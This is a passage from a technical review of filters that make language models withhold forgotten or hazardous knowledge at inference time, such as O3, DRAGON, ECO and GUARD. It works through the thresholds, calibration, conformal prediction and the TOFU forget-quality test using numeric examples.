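Here |*z*| is the length of *z*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 if *z* and *m* point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter blocks any query whose similarity is above a cut-off.

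Suppose the forget set has three questions on modifying viruses, with embeddings (1.2, 0.3), (1.0, 0.1) and (1.1, 0.5). Their centre is (1.1, 0.3). The table also includes the two permitted questions from the linear probe example.

| Query | *z* | Similarity to the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: virus question A | (1.2, 0.3) | 1.000 |
| Forbidden: virus question B | (1.0, 0.1) | 0.986 |
| Forbidden: virus question C | (1.1, 0.5) | 0.987 |
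| Permitted: a textbook question on virology | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.988 |
| Permitted: the French Revolution | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.381 |

The textbook question is more similar to the centre than forbidden questions B and C are, so any cut-off low enough to block all three forbidden questions also blocks the textbook question. A cut-off of 0.99 would let it through but would miss B and C.

A linear probe can separate these queries. With the original weights from the earlier example, the forbidden questions score 0.75, 0.71 and 0.67 and the textbook question scores 0.60, so a threshold of 0.63 classifies all five queries correctly. But a developer needs permitted examples like the textbook question to find such weights and a threshold.

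A single centre also works badly when the forget set covers unrelated subjects. If forbidden queries lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the centre is (0.5, 0.5). Each forbidden query has a similarity of 0.71 to the centre, while a permitted query at (0.7, 0.7) has a similarity of 1. The usual remedy is to compare each new query with the nearest stored forget example instead of the centre, as Bae and colleagues do in *CURaTE*. This method still treats the textbook question as forbidden, because its similarity to question C rounds to 1.000.

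### One-class detection in O3

Gao and colleagues' system, O3, uses out-of-distribution detection to let through queries that look unlike the forget examples. They leave the main model's weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to give wrong answers or refusals to the forget questions. A detector sets how strongly the adapter applies to each query. They train the detector, RoBERTa-large, on 80 per cent of the forget examples. It is a bigger version of the small language model that Liu and colleagues used.

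Its training is contrastive, which means that it pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes others apart. To make a matching pair, the program hides 15 per cent of the tokens in a forget example and pairs the result with the original. It then compares each masked text with every original in the batch and converts the similarities into shares Δ that add up to 1. The loss is the entropy of these shares,

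−Σ Δ × ln Δ,

added up over the texts in the batch and the detector's layers. Entropy is low when one original has nearly the whole share. With three originals, shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.90, and shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. The formula doesn't specify which original should have the largest share, so the method depends on each masked text starting out closest to its own original. A second loss, for predicting the hidden tokens, helps RoBERTa keep its earlier knowledge of language.

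This training uses only forget examples. It teaches the detector to tell them apart from each other, and any ability to tell them from permitted queries is a by-product.

To score a query, the program calculates two numbers at each layer and combines them. The first is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the query's embedding is from the average forget embedding and gives more weight to directions in which the forget examples vary little. Each deviation is divided by the standard deviation in that direction and squared, so a deviation of 2 counts as 1 where the standard deviation is 2, but as 16 where it is 0.5. The second is the cosine similarity to the nearest forget example. Gao and colleagues include it because a few examples give a poor estimate of how much the embeddings vary. TOFU's smallest forget set, for instance, leaves only 32 training questions for estimating variation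 across the 1,024 numbers in each RoBERTa-large embedding.

The query now has a list of scores *s*, one for each layer. An ordinary support vector machine takes two labelled groups and finds the boundary with the widest gap on either side. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around a single group. In O3, this boundary is a sphere around the score lists of the forget examples. If the sphere has centre *k* and radius *R*, the query's distance from the boundary is

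*d* = |*s* − *k*| − *R*,

which is negative inside the sphere.

O3 does not simply block queries inside the sphere. It converts *d* into a soft weight *w* and adds *w* times the adapter's output to the main model's own calculations. To set the weight, Gao and colleagues fit one bell curve to the distances of the training examples and another to those of the 20 per cent of forget examples they held back, and then average the curves. Let *p* be the share of the combined curve that lies below *d*, and *p*′ the share below the point equally far from the middle on the other side. Then

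*w* = σ(10 × (1 − |*p* − *p*′|)).

A query at the middle of the curve has *p* = *p*′ = 0.5 and a weight of almost 1, so it gets nearly the full adapter. For a query farther out than 95 per cent of the forget examples, *p* and *p*′ differ by about 0.9 and the weight is 0.73. As printed, the formula never gives a weight below 0.5, so even an unrelated question, such as one about the French Revolution, would get half of the adapter. Gao and colleagues intend a low weight to detach the adapter, so their code may scale the result differently.

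They tested how well the detector distinguished the forget set from various permitted questions, which came either from the same dataset or from two other sources. For the invented authors, the other sources were TOFU's questions on real authors and world facts, and for the four school subjects they were tests of common sense and elementary science. The table gives the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

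| Forget set | Forget examples | Against the same dataset | Against other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 2 authors | 40 | 0.978 | 0.990–0.992 |
| TOFU, 10 authors | 200 | 0.925 | 0.950–0.991 |
| TOFU, 20 authors | 400 | 0.930 | 0.988–0.992 |
| Biology | 1,192 | 0.995 | 0.994–0.995 |
| Physics | 595 | 0.998 | 0.998–0.999 |
| Chemistry | 403 | 1.000 | 0.998–0.999 |
| Economics | 237 | 0.999 | 0.998–0.999 |

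The detector does worst on retained TOFU authors, who differ from the forgotten ones only in identity. Its AUROC there is 0.925, but AUROC doesn't give the error rates at any particular cut-off. If the scores for forgotten and retained authors followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught 95 per cent of the forbidden questions would also block about 35 per cent of the questions about retained authors. For biology, the same calculation gives about 2 per cent. The two-class filters in the earlier sections did far better on TOFU, where they used retained authors as their permitted examples.

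Using every layer helped most in the difficult cases. Using only the last layer lowered the AUROC against retained authors from 0.925 to 0.756 for ten authors and from 0.930 to 0.821 for twenty.

Despite these detection results, O3 as a whole did little harm to retained knowledge. After the third TOFU request, accuracy on questions about retained authors was 84.9 per cent, down from 85.8 before unlearning. Accuracy on forget questions fell from 85.3 to 15.5 per cent for those used in training and from 90.0 to 19.7 per cent for those not used. With only ten forget questions per request, accuracy on retained authors was still 85.0 per cent.

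O3's good accuracy on retained requests is probably due in part to its adapter. On CLINC150, a dataset of short requests to a virtual assistant, Gao and colleagues varied a penalty that keeps the adapter's changes for one unlearning request separate from those for the next. Accuracy on retained requests was 21.8 per cent without the penalty and 97.0 per cent at the chosen setting. The penalty applies only to the adapter, so it could not have made this much difference if the detector had kept retained requests away from the adapter. O3's retained accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a low false positive rate.

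Gao and colleagues also replaced the soft weight with an on-off rule that applied the adapter only when *d* fell within the range of the forget examples. Accuracy on forgotten science questions rose from 9.3 to 38.0 per cent, while retained accuracy hardly changed. They take this as support for the soft weight. But the result is hard to explain, because the range was calculated from the forget examples and should include all of them.

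### DRAGON and its detector

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) say the detector in *DRAGON* also needs no retain data. It compares each query with an "unlearn store" of rewritten forget prompts. If it flags the query, a second model writes reasoning instructions for handling it, and the system puts these in front of the query before the main model answers.

Llama 3.1 70B writes four paraphrases of each forget prompt, and the program stores the one closest in meaning to the original. The store contains no answers, so a leak would not reveal them. For private records, it holds only the embeddings of the paraphrases.

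For TOFU, the detector adds up three numbers:

score = name match + highest similarity + classifier vote.

The name match is 1 if the query contains a forgotten author's name and 0 otherwise. The highest similarity is the query's cosine similarity to the nearest stored paraphrase. The vote is 1 if a small trained classifier labels the query private and 0 otherwise. A question about Carmen Montenegro might score 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9, while the same question about Raven Marais, if she is an author to retain, might score 0 + 0.7 + 0 = 0.7. The name match alone would separate most of TOFU's forget and retain questions, so good results on TOFU are little evidence of how well the other two parts work.

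Hazardous knowledge can't be detected by matching names, so for WMDP the detector combines a classifier's prediction with two measures of similarity between the query and the stored prompts. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual tokens, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share. The classifier is a RoBERTa model trained on 300 synthetic harmful questions and a random selection of ordinary questions from MMLU.

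Those MMLU questions are permitted examples, so the claim to need no retain data doesn't hold for this part of the system. It also fails for MUSE, a benchmark on forgetting news articles and the Harry Potter books, where Wang and colleagues train the classifier on both forget and retain text. On WMDP, the claim is true only in the narrower sense that the developer can use public questions instead of the model's original retain data. This is still useful to a provider that has lost its training data, but the classifier is an ordinary two-class filter.

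Wang and colleagues compare their detector with Liu and colleagues' RoBERTa classifier and with a prompted GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of forget questions that each flagged.

| Detector | TOFU, 2 / 10 / 20 authors | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGON | 100 / 100 / 100 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 100 / 100 / 100 | 84.2 | 78.2 | 79.4 |
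| Prompted GPT-4o | 95.0 / 97.5 / 92.2 | 93.1 | 100 | 97.5 |

The table has no figures for permitted queries, so it can't show over-filtering. Over-filtering may partly explain GPT-4o's high WMDP figures, because the prompt that Wang and colleagues print includes the exam question from Thaker and colleagues' filter but omits the topic question that lets ordinary queries through. When Pan and Wang asked other judges both questions, those judges flagged far less of WMDP. GPT-4o's TOFU figures are probably not a new measurement, because they match those that Thaker and colleagues published for GPT-4 on draft answers.

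The main models' scores on permitted questions are more informative. With DRAGON, MMLU accuracy fell from 59.0 to 58.9 per cent for Zephyr-7B and from 67.6 to 67.5 for Mixtral, and stayed at 68.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. If Zephyr answered flagged questions at chance, its drop would mean the filter flagged about 0.3 per cent of MMLU. Zephyr's accuracy on the three WMDP subjects fell to between 23.5 and 26.8 per cent, so the filter was clearly active. On TOFU, a combined measure of the model's remaining ability fell only from 0.6339 to 0.6337 for all three forget sets.

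DRAGON seems to block very few MMLU questions. But the classifier's permitted examples also came from MMLU, so the result may not hold for users whose questions differ from MMLU's.

### A filter for an export-control assistant

A filter can also use the centre of the permitted queries, if those are the narrower set. *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, 2026) describes filters for a Japanese assistant that answers questions about export controls. These are topic filters, not unlearning filters, and are meant to keep the public from using an expensive model for unrelated purposes. They refuse queries that are too far from the centre of the permitted questions, whereas a filter built on a forget set refuses queries that are too close to the centre of that set.

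They had an expert who handles such enquiries from researchers write 86 permitted questions, because real enquiries were too sensitive to use. They averaged the embeddings of these questions to get the centre, which required no off-topic examples. To set the cut-off, they added 86 off-topic questions and chose the value that sorted all 172 most accurately. For comparison, they trained an ordinary two-class support vector machine on the same 172 questions.

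To test whether filters built from Japanese examples would work in English, the researchers translated 34 other off-topic queries into English and counted how many the filters refused with each of five embedding models.

| Embedding model | Centre-based filter | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese BERT | 34 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 27 of 34 | 33 of 34 |
| Multilingual E5 | 34 of 34 | 33 of 34 |
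| BGE-M3 | 28 of 34 | 33 of 34 |
| BGE Gemma 2 | 34 of 34 | 34 of 34 |

The support vector machine was more consistent, missing at most one query for any model. With only 34 queries, though, a filter that refuses all of them could still have a true miss rate of about 8 per cent.

The test included no permitted questions in English, so it can't establish Rzepka and colleagues' conclusion that the strongest multilingual models transfer well between Japanese and English. An embedding model might place all English text far from the Japanese centre, and the filter would then refuse every English query, including permitted questions about export controls. The Japanese-only BERT got a perfect score, which suggests that this is a real possibility. Rzepka and colleagues also remark that such a score is more natural for a Japanese model.

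Rzepka and colleagues also tested the filters on off-topic Japanese queries disguised as relevant ones, including 336 from a second dataset. With the Gemma model, the centre-based filter refused at least 98.5 per cent of those 336 at every level of disguise, while the support vector machine's rate fell from 98.2 to 51.5 per cent as the disguise became heavier. They therefore call the centre-based filter more robust, but its advantage depends on Gemma, one of five embedding models tested. With the other four, the support vector machine did better at the heaviest level of disguise, refusing between 57 and 70 per cent of the queries, while the centre-based filter refused between 9 and 58 per cent.

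Rzepka and colleagues did not measure how often either filter refuses new permitted questions in Japanese. Choosing the cut-off for accuracy on the 172 questions gives some protection against a filter that refuses everything. But the 86 permitted questions among them also determined the centre, so they probably lie closer to it than a new user's questions would, and the refusal rate for real users could be considerably higher than on those 86.

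### Setting the cut-off with forget examples alone

A developer who has only forget examples can still choose a cut-off by holding back some of the examples, scoring them, and picking a value that catches, say, 95 per cent of them. This gives an estimate of the false negative rate but not of the false positive rate, which depends on what else users ask.

In the centre example, a cut-off of 0.98 catches all three forbidden questions but also blocks ordinary virology. If the filter blocks no other permitted queries, its false positive rate is 0.1 per cent when one permitted query in 1,000 is about ordinary virology, and 50 per cent at a medical school where half of permitted queries are. The forget set, filter and cut-off are the same in both cases, so more forget examples would not help the developer tell which rate to expect.

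Gao and colleagues trained O3 without retained examples, but they too used some to choose the multiplier in the soft weight. They compared several values on forgotten and retained questions and chose 10. A multiplier of 100 suppressed forgotten science knowledge slightly better but reduced retained accuracy from 91.2 to 90.0 per cent, a drop that a developer without retained questions could not have measured.

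A filter can therefore be trained without retain data, but testing it still requires some. A provider that has lost its original data can write permitted questions or take them from public benchmarks. Once the service is running, it can also use unlabelled traffic to estimate a minimum false positive rate. Suppose the filter flags 2 per cent of all queries, and the provider is confident that no more than one query in 1,000 is forbidden. Then at least 1.9 per cent of all queries are permitted ones that the filter blocked, so the false positive rate is at least 1.9 per cent. This estimate depends on the provider's guess about how rare forbidden queries are, and some users will already have had harmless questions refused by the time it is made.

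## Choosing the threshold, and what a wrong decision costs

A developer who has queries labelled as forbidden or permitted can count a filter's errors at each threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer permitted queries but lets more forbidden ones through. Suppose a filter gives these results on 100 forbidden and 1,000 permitted queries.

| Threshold | Forbidden and missed | Permitted and blocked |
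|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 22 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 1 |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a wrongly blocked query. If they are equally bad, 0.7 is best, with 30 errors in total. If a miss is five times as bad, 0.5 is best, with a weighted total of 5 × 10 + 30 = 80. If it is ten times as bad, 0.3 is best, with a weighted total of 10 × 4 + 80 = 120. These ratios apply only to this mix of forbidden and permitted queries. In a service with one forbidden query for every 1,000 permitted ones, a miss would have to be more than about 180 times as bad as a wrong block to justify lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5.

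If the score *p* is an accurate probability that the query is forbidden, the developer can calculate the threshold directly. Passing the query has an expected cost of *p* × *C*_miss, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*_block. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*p* > *C*_block ÷ (*C*_block + *C*_miss).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the filter should block anything above 0.1.

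However, many filters' scores are not accurate probabilities. Some classifiers in earlier sections were trained with each forbidden example weighted 99 times as heavily as a permitted one, which multiplies the odds implied by their scores by about 99. If forbidden queries are as rare in use as in the training data, a score of 0.5 from such a classifier means the query has about a 1 per cent probability of being forbidden, and the probability threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a score of about 0.92.

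### Reading a score from a prompted judge

A prompted judge that answers yes or no gives the developer no score to adjust. But before it writes a word, a language model calculates a number *z* for every word it could write next. If the developer has access to these numbers, they can calculate a score from the two that matter:

*p* = e^(*z*_yes) ÷ (e^(*z*_yes) + e^(*z*_no)).

If *z* is 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no", *p* is 0.88. The judge would output "yes", but a filter with a threshold of 0.9 would let the query through.

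*OpenGuardrails* (2025) and *TWGuard* (2026) describe guard models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe text. Their scores come from the probability of the first word, "safe" or "unsafe". *OpenGuardrails* seems to go too far in claiming that a rival model cannot be tuned this way because it writes its verdict inside a longer text tag. A developer who can see the model's probabilities could presumably read them where the verdict appears, but could not do this with a hosted judge that returns only text.

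A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, one groups verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group. Suppose a judge gives 80 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95, of which 75 per cent are right, and 20 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 60 per cent are right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0, or 16 per cent.

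Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured this error for nine guard models. For the six that could classify prompts, the average error ranged from 14.4 to 28.5 per cent, and the researchers consider anything above 10 per cent poor. Most of the models they examined in detail gave the majority of their verdicts with more than 90 per cent confidence, which their accuracy did not justify. The original Llama Guard's error was 9.0 per cent on one set of prompts and 68.1 per cent on another, so a developer can't measure the error once and apply the same correction everywhere.

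Simple corrections help. One is temperature scaling, which divides the *z* values by a constant that the developer fits on labelled examples. With a constant of 2, values of 4 and 0 become 2 and 0, and *p* falls from 0.98 to 0.88. Another is contextual calibration, which corrects a judge's general leaning towards one label. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that it worked better than temperature scaling for prompts and needed no labelled examples.

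With only two labels, neither correction changes how the judge ranks queries. The corrections therefore don't help a developer who sets the threshold by counting errors on labelled queries, because the same queries end up above it. Calibration matters when the threshold comes from the cost formula, or when someone reads the score as a probability.

Adjusting the threshold is even harder when the judge reasons before giving its verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for text and images. The one that gives only a label has a calibration error of 4.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent after temperature scaling. The one that reasons first has 99.8 per cent of its scores at 0 or 1, probably because its written reasoning has settled the verdict before it reaches the label. Moving its threshold between those values therefore changes almost no decisions, and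 when the developer limits false positives to 1 per cent, the guard keeps only about a tenth of its recall. The paper promotes the label-only guard, but AegisLLM's Orchestrator would probably have the same difficulty, because it also writes out its reasoning first.

### Tuning on a calibration set

Liu and colleagues, who developed the filter with fully fine-tuned classifiers, call their system ECO, for Embedding-COrrupted Prompts. They describe two ways to set its threshold. The first is to choose the value with the lowest false positive and false negative rates on a calibration set of labelled queries kept apart from the training data. This rule is incomplete because the value that minimises one rate rarely minimises the other.

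*CrisisFake* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, gives two complete rules for choosing a threshold. The first minimises the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate. In the table at the start of this section, this gives a threshold of 0.3, where the sum is 4 + 8 = 12 per cent. The second sets a maximum false positive rate and takes the threshold with the fewest misses within that limit. With a limit of 1 per cent, this gives 0.7. The second rule is easier to defend for a service with few forbidden queries, because the first weights the two rates equally, even though a percentage point of the false positive rate affects far more people than a percentage point of the miss rate.

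A threshold that meets a target on the calibration set may miss it on new data. In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), thresholds for watermark detection were meant to give a false positive rate of 5 per cent, but the rate on held-out data ranged from 2.4 to 8.6 per cent over 20 random splits of the data into 200 and 800 examples.

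The developer also has to set the threshold again after changing the model behind the filter. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six small models that decide when to offer a user a hint. The threshold that gave a false alarm rate of 2 per cent varied more than threefold between them, and the model that ranked cases best was the worst calibrated. A probe that reads the main model's hidden states has this problem whenever the provider updates that model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a probe as damaged if, at the old threshold, an update at least doubles its false positives or cuts them by at least half. A drop in false positives can mean that the probe now flags fewer inputs of every kind, including those it should catch.

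### Conformal prediction

Liu and colleagues' second method, split conformal prediction, starts from a target error rate α. For each of *n* calibration queries, the developer calculates how unlikely the classifier considered the true label:

*s* = 1 − (the classifier's probability for the true label).

They then sort these scores and take as the cut-off *q* the one in position

*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up,

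counting from the smallest. For a new query, the method keeps every label whose own score is no higher than *q*. It may keep "forbidden", "permitted", both or neither, and ECO treats the query as forbidden whenever that label is among those kept.

With 99 calibration scores and a target error of 5 per cent, *k* is 100 × 0.95, or 95. Suppose the 95th smallest score is 0.7.

| Probability that the query is forbidden | Score for "forbidden" | Score for "permitted" | Labels kept | Decision |
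|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | Forbidden | Block |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Both | Block |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Permitted | Pass |

With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the second query would have passed. For a filter with two labels, the procedure amounts to a threshold of 1 − *q*, here 0.3. It can also make the filter more lenient. If the classifier did so well on the calibration set that *q* was 0.2, the threshold would be 0.8, and a query with a probability of 0.5 would keep neither label and pass.

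The method has at least a 95 per cent chance of keeping the true label if the new query comes from the same source as the calibration queries. The new query's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the method keeps the true label when that score is among the 95 smallest. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration queries and the new one together would not change their joint probabilities. Users break this condition when their questions differ from the calibration set or when they reword a question until it passes.

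The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. First, it holds only on average over possible calibration sets, as Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*. With 99 calibration queries, the true error rate for a particular cut-off could easily be from 2 to 10 per cent. Second, it averages over both kinds of query, so if only one query in 20 is forbidden, a filter could miss every forbidden query and still meet a 5 per cent target. Third, it doesn't limit over-filtering, because a permitted query that keeps both labels counts as a success even though ECO blocks it.

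A developer can fix the second weakness by calculating *q* from forbidden calibration queries alone, so that the target applies directly to the false negative rate. This requires at least 19 such queries for a target of 5 per cent and 99 for a target of 1 per cent, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

### A test with two chemistry examples

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on a WMDP classifier trained on only 100 biology questions, 100 cybersecurity questions and two chemistry questions. The table gives the classifier's error rates on new questions. The last column covers the 41,297 general benchmark questions described earlier.

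| Threshold | Forbidden and missed | Retain questions blocked | General questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned (0.5) | 26.8% | 8.4% | 18.5% |
| Tuned on a calibration set | 27.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Conformal prediction | 12.5% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

Tuning cut the number of general questions wrongly blocked from about 7,600 to about 120 and hardly changed the number of misses. Conformal prediction more than halved the misses but blocked about 3,500 general questions. In one passage of the paper, uncertain queries are counted as negative, meaning permitted, but in the results caption they are counted as positive, meaning blocked. Only the caption is consistent with the fall in misses.

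The shortage of chemistry examples, which Liu and colleagues blame for the high miss rates, can't fully explain them. Chemistry makes up only about a tenth of WMDP, so a filter that missed every chemistry question and no others would have a false negative rate of about 10 per cent. Most of the misses before conformal prediction must have been in biology and cybersecurity, for which 100 examples each were evidently too few.

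The three rows also can't all come from one classifier. Conformal prediction only moves the threshold, and a threshold low enough to halve the misses must block at least as many general questions as before, but the share blocked fell from 18.5 to 8.4 per cent. The ordinary WMDP classifier shows a similar inconsistency, with no errors on new questions before tuning and errors of both kinds afterwards. Liu and colleagues may have retrained the classifiers between measurements. The results are therefore reasonable evidence of which way each method moves the errors, but weak evidence of how far.

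The last two rows, taken at face value, let a provider estimate how many more permitted queries it would block for each additional forbidden one it catches. In a million queries, of which 1,000 are forbidden and the rest resemble the general questions, conformal prediction would catch about 147 more forbidden queries than the tuned threshold and block about 81,000 more permitted ones, or about 550 for each additional catch. That might be acceptable when the forbidden subject is how to make a pathogen, but is hard to justify when it is the plot of a novel. Liu and colleagues recommend conformal prediction for high-risk subjects, but they say that it reduces false positives, whereas compared with the tuned threshold it increases false positives and reduces false negatives.

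Conformal prediction can also control an output filter. In Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' system, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores each draft answer from 0 to 10. If the score is too low, the main model rewrites the answer using Gemini's comments. The developer chooses the passing score and uses conformal prediction to set the maximum number of drafts. To do this, the developer counts how many drafts each calibration prompt needs and chooses a limit that is enough for, say, 90 per cent of them.

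This guarantee covers the judge's approval, but an approved answer can still leak information. One model needed 21 drafts to get the judge's approval when asked when the first Harry Potter book appeared, and the last draft still placed the book in the second half of the 1990s. If the judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the answer, the guarantee falls from 90 to 81 per cent. That independence is doubtful, because a model that rewrites an answer up to 21 times has many chances to produce one that the judge wrongly approves. If the judge approves none of the drafts, the system sends the best one, although a cautious provider could refuse instead.

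### What happens to a flagged query

The system's response to flagged queries affects the harm done by wrongly flagging a query, but not the harm done by missing one, because the unchanged main model answers missed queries in full.

| Response | Effect on a forbidden query | Effect on a permitted query flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The user gets no answer | The user gets no answer but knows it, and can reword the question or look elsewhere |
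| Deliberately wrong answer | The user gets false information | The user gets false information without warning |
| ECO's corrupted embeddings | The model answers a distorted question | The user gets an unreliable answer without warning |
| GUARD's blocked words | The model answers without the recorded key phrases | The answer may still be right, unless it needs a blocked word |

The threshold depends on these costs. Suppose a miss costs 9 units and a mistaken refusal costs 1. The cost formula then gives a threshold of 0.1. If the system gives false answers instead of refusing, and a mistaken one costs 6 units because someone may act on it, the threshold rises to 6 ÷ 15, or 0.4. Refusals also produce complaints, which help the provider discover over-filtering, whereas users who receive a plausible false answer may never notice the error.

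ECO distorts the main model's token embeddings before they reach its first layer. The main version adds random noise to the first number in each embedding. For TOFU, another small classifier finds the names in the prompt, presumably so that the noise falls on the author's name and leaves the rest of the question readable. The model then answers as if the question were about someone who wasn't in its training data.

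The strength of the noise, σ, has to be large enough to hide the subject. Liu and colleagues choose a target for the model's behaviour, such as 25 per cent accuracy on four-option questions, and let *d*(σ) be the distance from that target. To see which way to adjust σ, they run the model with slightly more and slightly less noise and estimate the slope:

*g* = [*d*(σ + μ) − *d*(σ − μ)] ÷ 2μ.

They then replace σ with σ − η × *g*, where η sets the step size. Suppose σ is 10, μ is 1 and η is 50. If the distance is 0.10 when the noise strength is 11 and 0.14 when it is 9, then *g* is −0.02 and σ rises to 11. The method needs only the model's outputs. For WMDP, Liu and colleagues tuned σ on one 7-billion-parameter model with 100 synthetic questions and reused that value for all the other models.

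GUARD, the system that uses a small neural network as its filter, changes the answer instead of the question. When its classifier flags a query, GUARD finds the closest entry in the forget set and extracts the key phrases from that entry's answer. For example, one TOFU question is about the profession of the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, another invented author. The recorded answer is that he is a civil engineer, so GUARD would block "civil engineer". As the main model writes, GUARD keeps seven candidate continuations at a time and discards any that contain a blocked phrase or end in a word too close in meaning to one.

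A mistake in the filter may do little harm here. If GUARD wrongly flags a question about Raven Marais's birthplace, blocking the words "civil engineer" shouldn't affect the answer. It would matter if the question were about the profession of Marais's father and the father were also an engineer.

Even when the classifier correctly flags a question, the search can find the wrong entry, and the system may then block irrelevant words and let the forgotten fact through. Deng and colleagues report that their simpler search found the right entry for 91 to 95 per cent of reworded TOFU questions, or 96 to 97 per cent when a second model re-ranked the results. With 20 authors to forget, the classifier misses 1 per cent of paraphrased questions and the simpler search fails on 9.3 per cent, so up to about 10 per cent could leak. If the system refused flagged questions instead, only the 1 per cent that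 the classifier misses could leak.

### The forget-quality test

ECO and GUARD avoid a fixed refusal because unlearning is defined as matching a model that never saw the forget set. Asked about an unknown author, such a model would usually guess instead of refusing. TOFU's forget-quality test checks for this match by comparing how strongly the unlearned model and a model that never saw the forget set prefer wrong answers to the right one.

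For each forget question, the dataset supplies a paraphrase of the right answer and several wrong answers. The test calculates the model's probability for each, adjusted for length, and then the truth ratio:

*R* = (geometric mean of the wrong answers' probabilities) ÷ (probability of the right answer).

Suppose two wrong answers have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, so their geometric mean is 0.14. The ratio is this mean divided by the probability of the right answer. A model that retains information about the author might give the right answer a probability of 0.4, for a ratio of 0.35. A model that was never trained on text about the author might give it 0.15, for a ratio of 0.94.

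The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares all the ratios from the unlearned model with all those from a model retrained without the forget set. It finds the largest gap *D* between the two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60 per cent of one model's ratios are below 0.7 and only 35 per cent of the other's are, the gap at that point is 0.25. Forget quality is the test's *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as *D* if both sets came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means that the test finds no evidence of a difference between the models, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as a failure.

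A system that refuses every forget question fails this test, however accurate its filter. A retrained model assigns higher probability to some answers than to others, and its ratios vary from question to question, which a fixed reply can't reproduce. Deng and colleagues tested an idealised output filter that catches every leak with no false alarms and replies "I'm not sure". With two authors to forget and Llama 2 7B as the main model, the filter scored 0.0002 and GUARD scored 0.1649.

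GUARD's score is a *p*-value that depends partly on the number of questions, so its fall below 0.05 when there are more authors to forget does not by itself show a collapse. With *n* questions per model, the *p*-value is roughly 2e^(−*n* × *D*²), so readers can calculate *D* from the published scores.

| Authors to forget | Questions | GUARD, *p* | GUARD, *D* | Perfect output filter, *p* | Perfect output filter, *D* |
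|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0002 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.00002 | 0.24 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.44 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000006 | 0.19 | 1 × 10⁻²² | 0.36 |

The gap between GUARD and the retrained model gets smaller as the forget set grows. GUARD passes when the forget set has two authors only because 40 questions are too few to detect a gap of that size. The refusing filter is further from the retrained model in every case, so GUARD still ranks ahead of it, but judging by the *p*-values alone would greatly exaggerate how GUARD's performance changes.

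ECO does better in its own paper. The version that sets parts of the embeddings to zero scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on all three forget sets with the same main model. The two papers' scores aren't directly comparable, because the original model, before unlearning, scored 0.003 on the two-author forget set in one paper and 0.000004 in the other. ECO's result also depends on the kind and strength of the distortion. When Liu and colleagues flipped the sign of every number in the selected tokens' embeddings, the score on the two-author set was 0.0002, the same as for the refusing filter. The system failed because it favored wrong answers too strongly, which raised the ratios well above the retrained model's.

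A high score doesn't show that the answers look natural either, because the test uses only the model's probabilities for prepared answers, not the text it generates. ECO's random-noise version scored 0.92 with two authors, but its answers shared only 5 per cent of the recorded answers' wording, measured by the longest common sequence of words. The overlap was 38 per cent for the retrained model, since even a wrong guess repeats the author's name and the phrasing of the question.

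### When a refusal is the better answer

In Deng and colleagues' experiment, the retrained model answered a question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father by describing him as a respected teacher in their hometown. Such an answer scores well on the forget-quality test and is harmless when the author is invented. But if a real person had asked a company to delete their data, the company would have replaced a true statement about their family with a false one.

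When users might act on the answer, as with medicine, law or facts about living people, a refusal is usually better for them than a reply imitating a model that never learned the material. A refusal is also safer when the filter makes many mistakes, because it harms a student with an ordinary virology question less than a confident wrong answer would. For hazardous subjects, there is little reason to imitate such a model, because the aim is to withhold the material and users can know that the model learned it.

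The strongest case for imitation is privacy. If a system refuses only questions about people who have requested deletion, anyone can find out who they are by asking about a list of names. A provider can avoid this without inventing facts by having the model say it has no reliable information about forgotten people, and give the same reply for people it has never heard of.

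## What happens as forget requests accumulate

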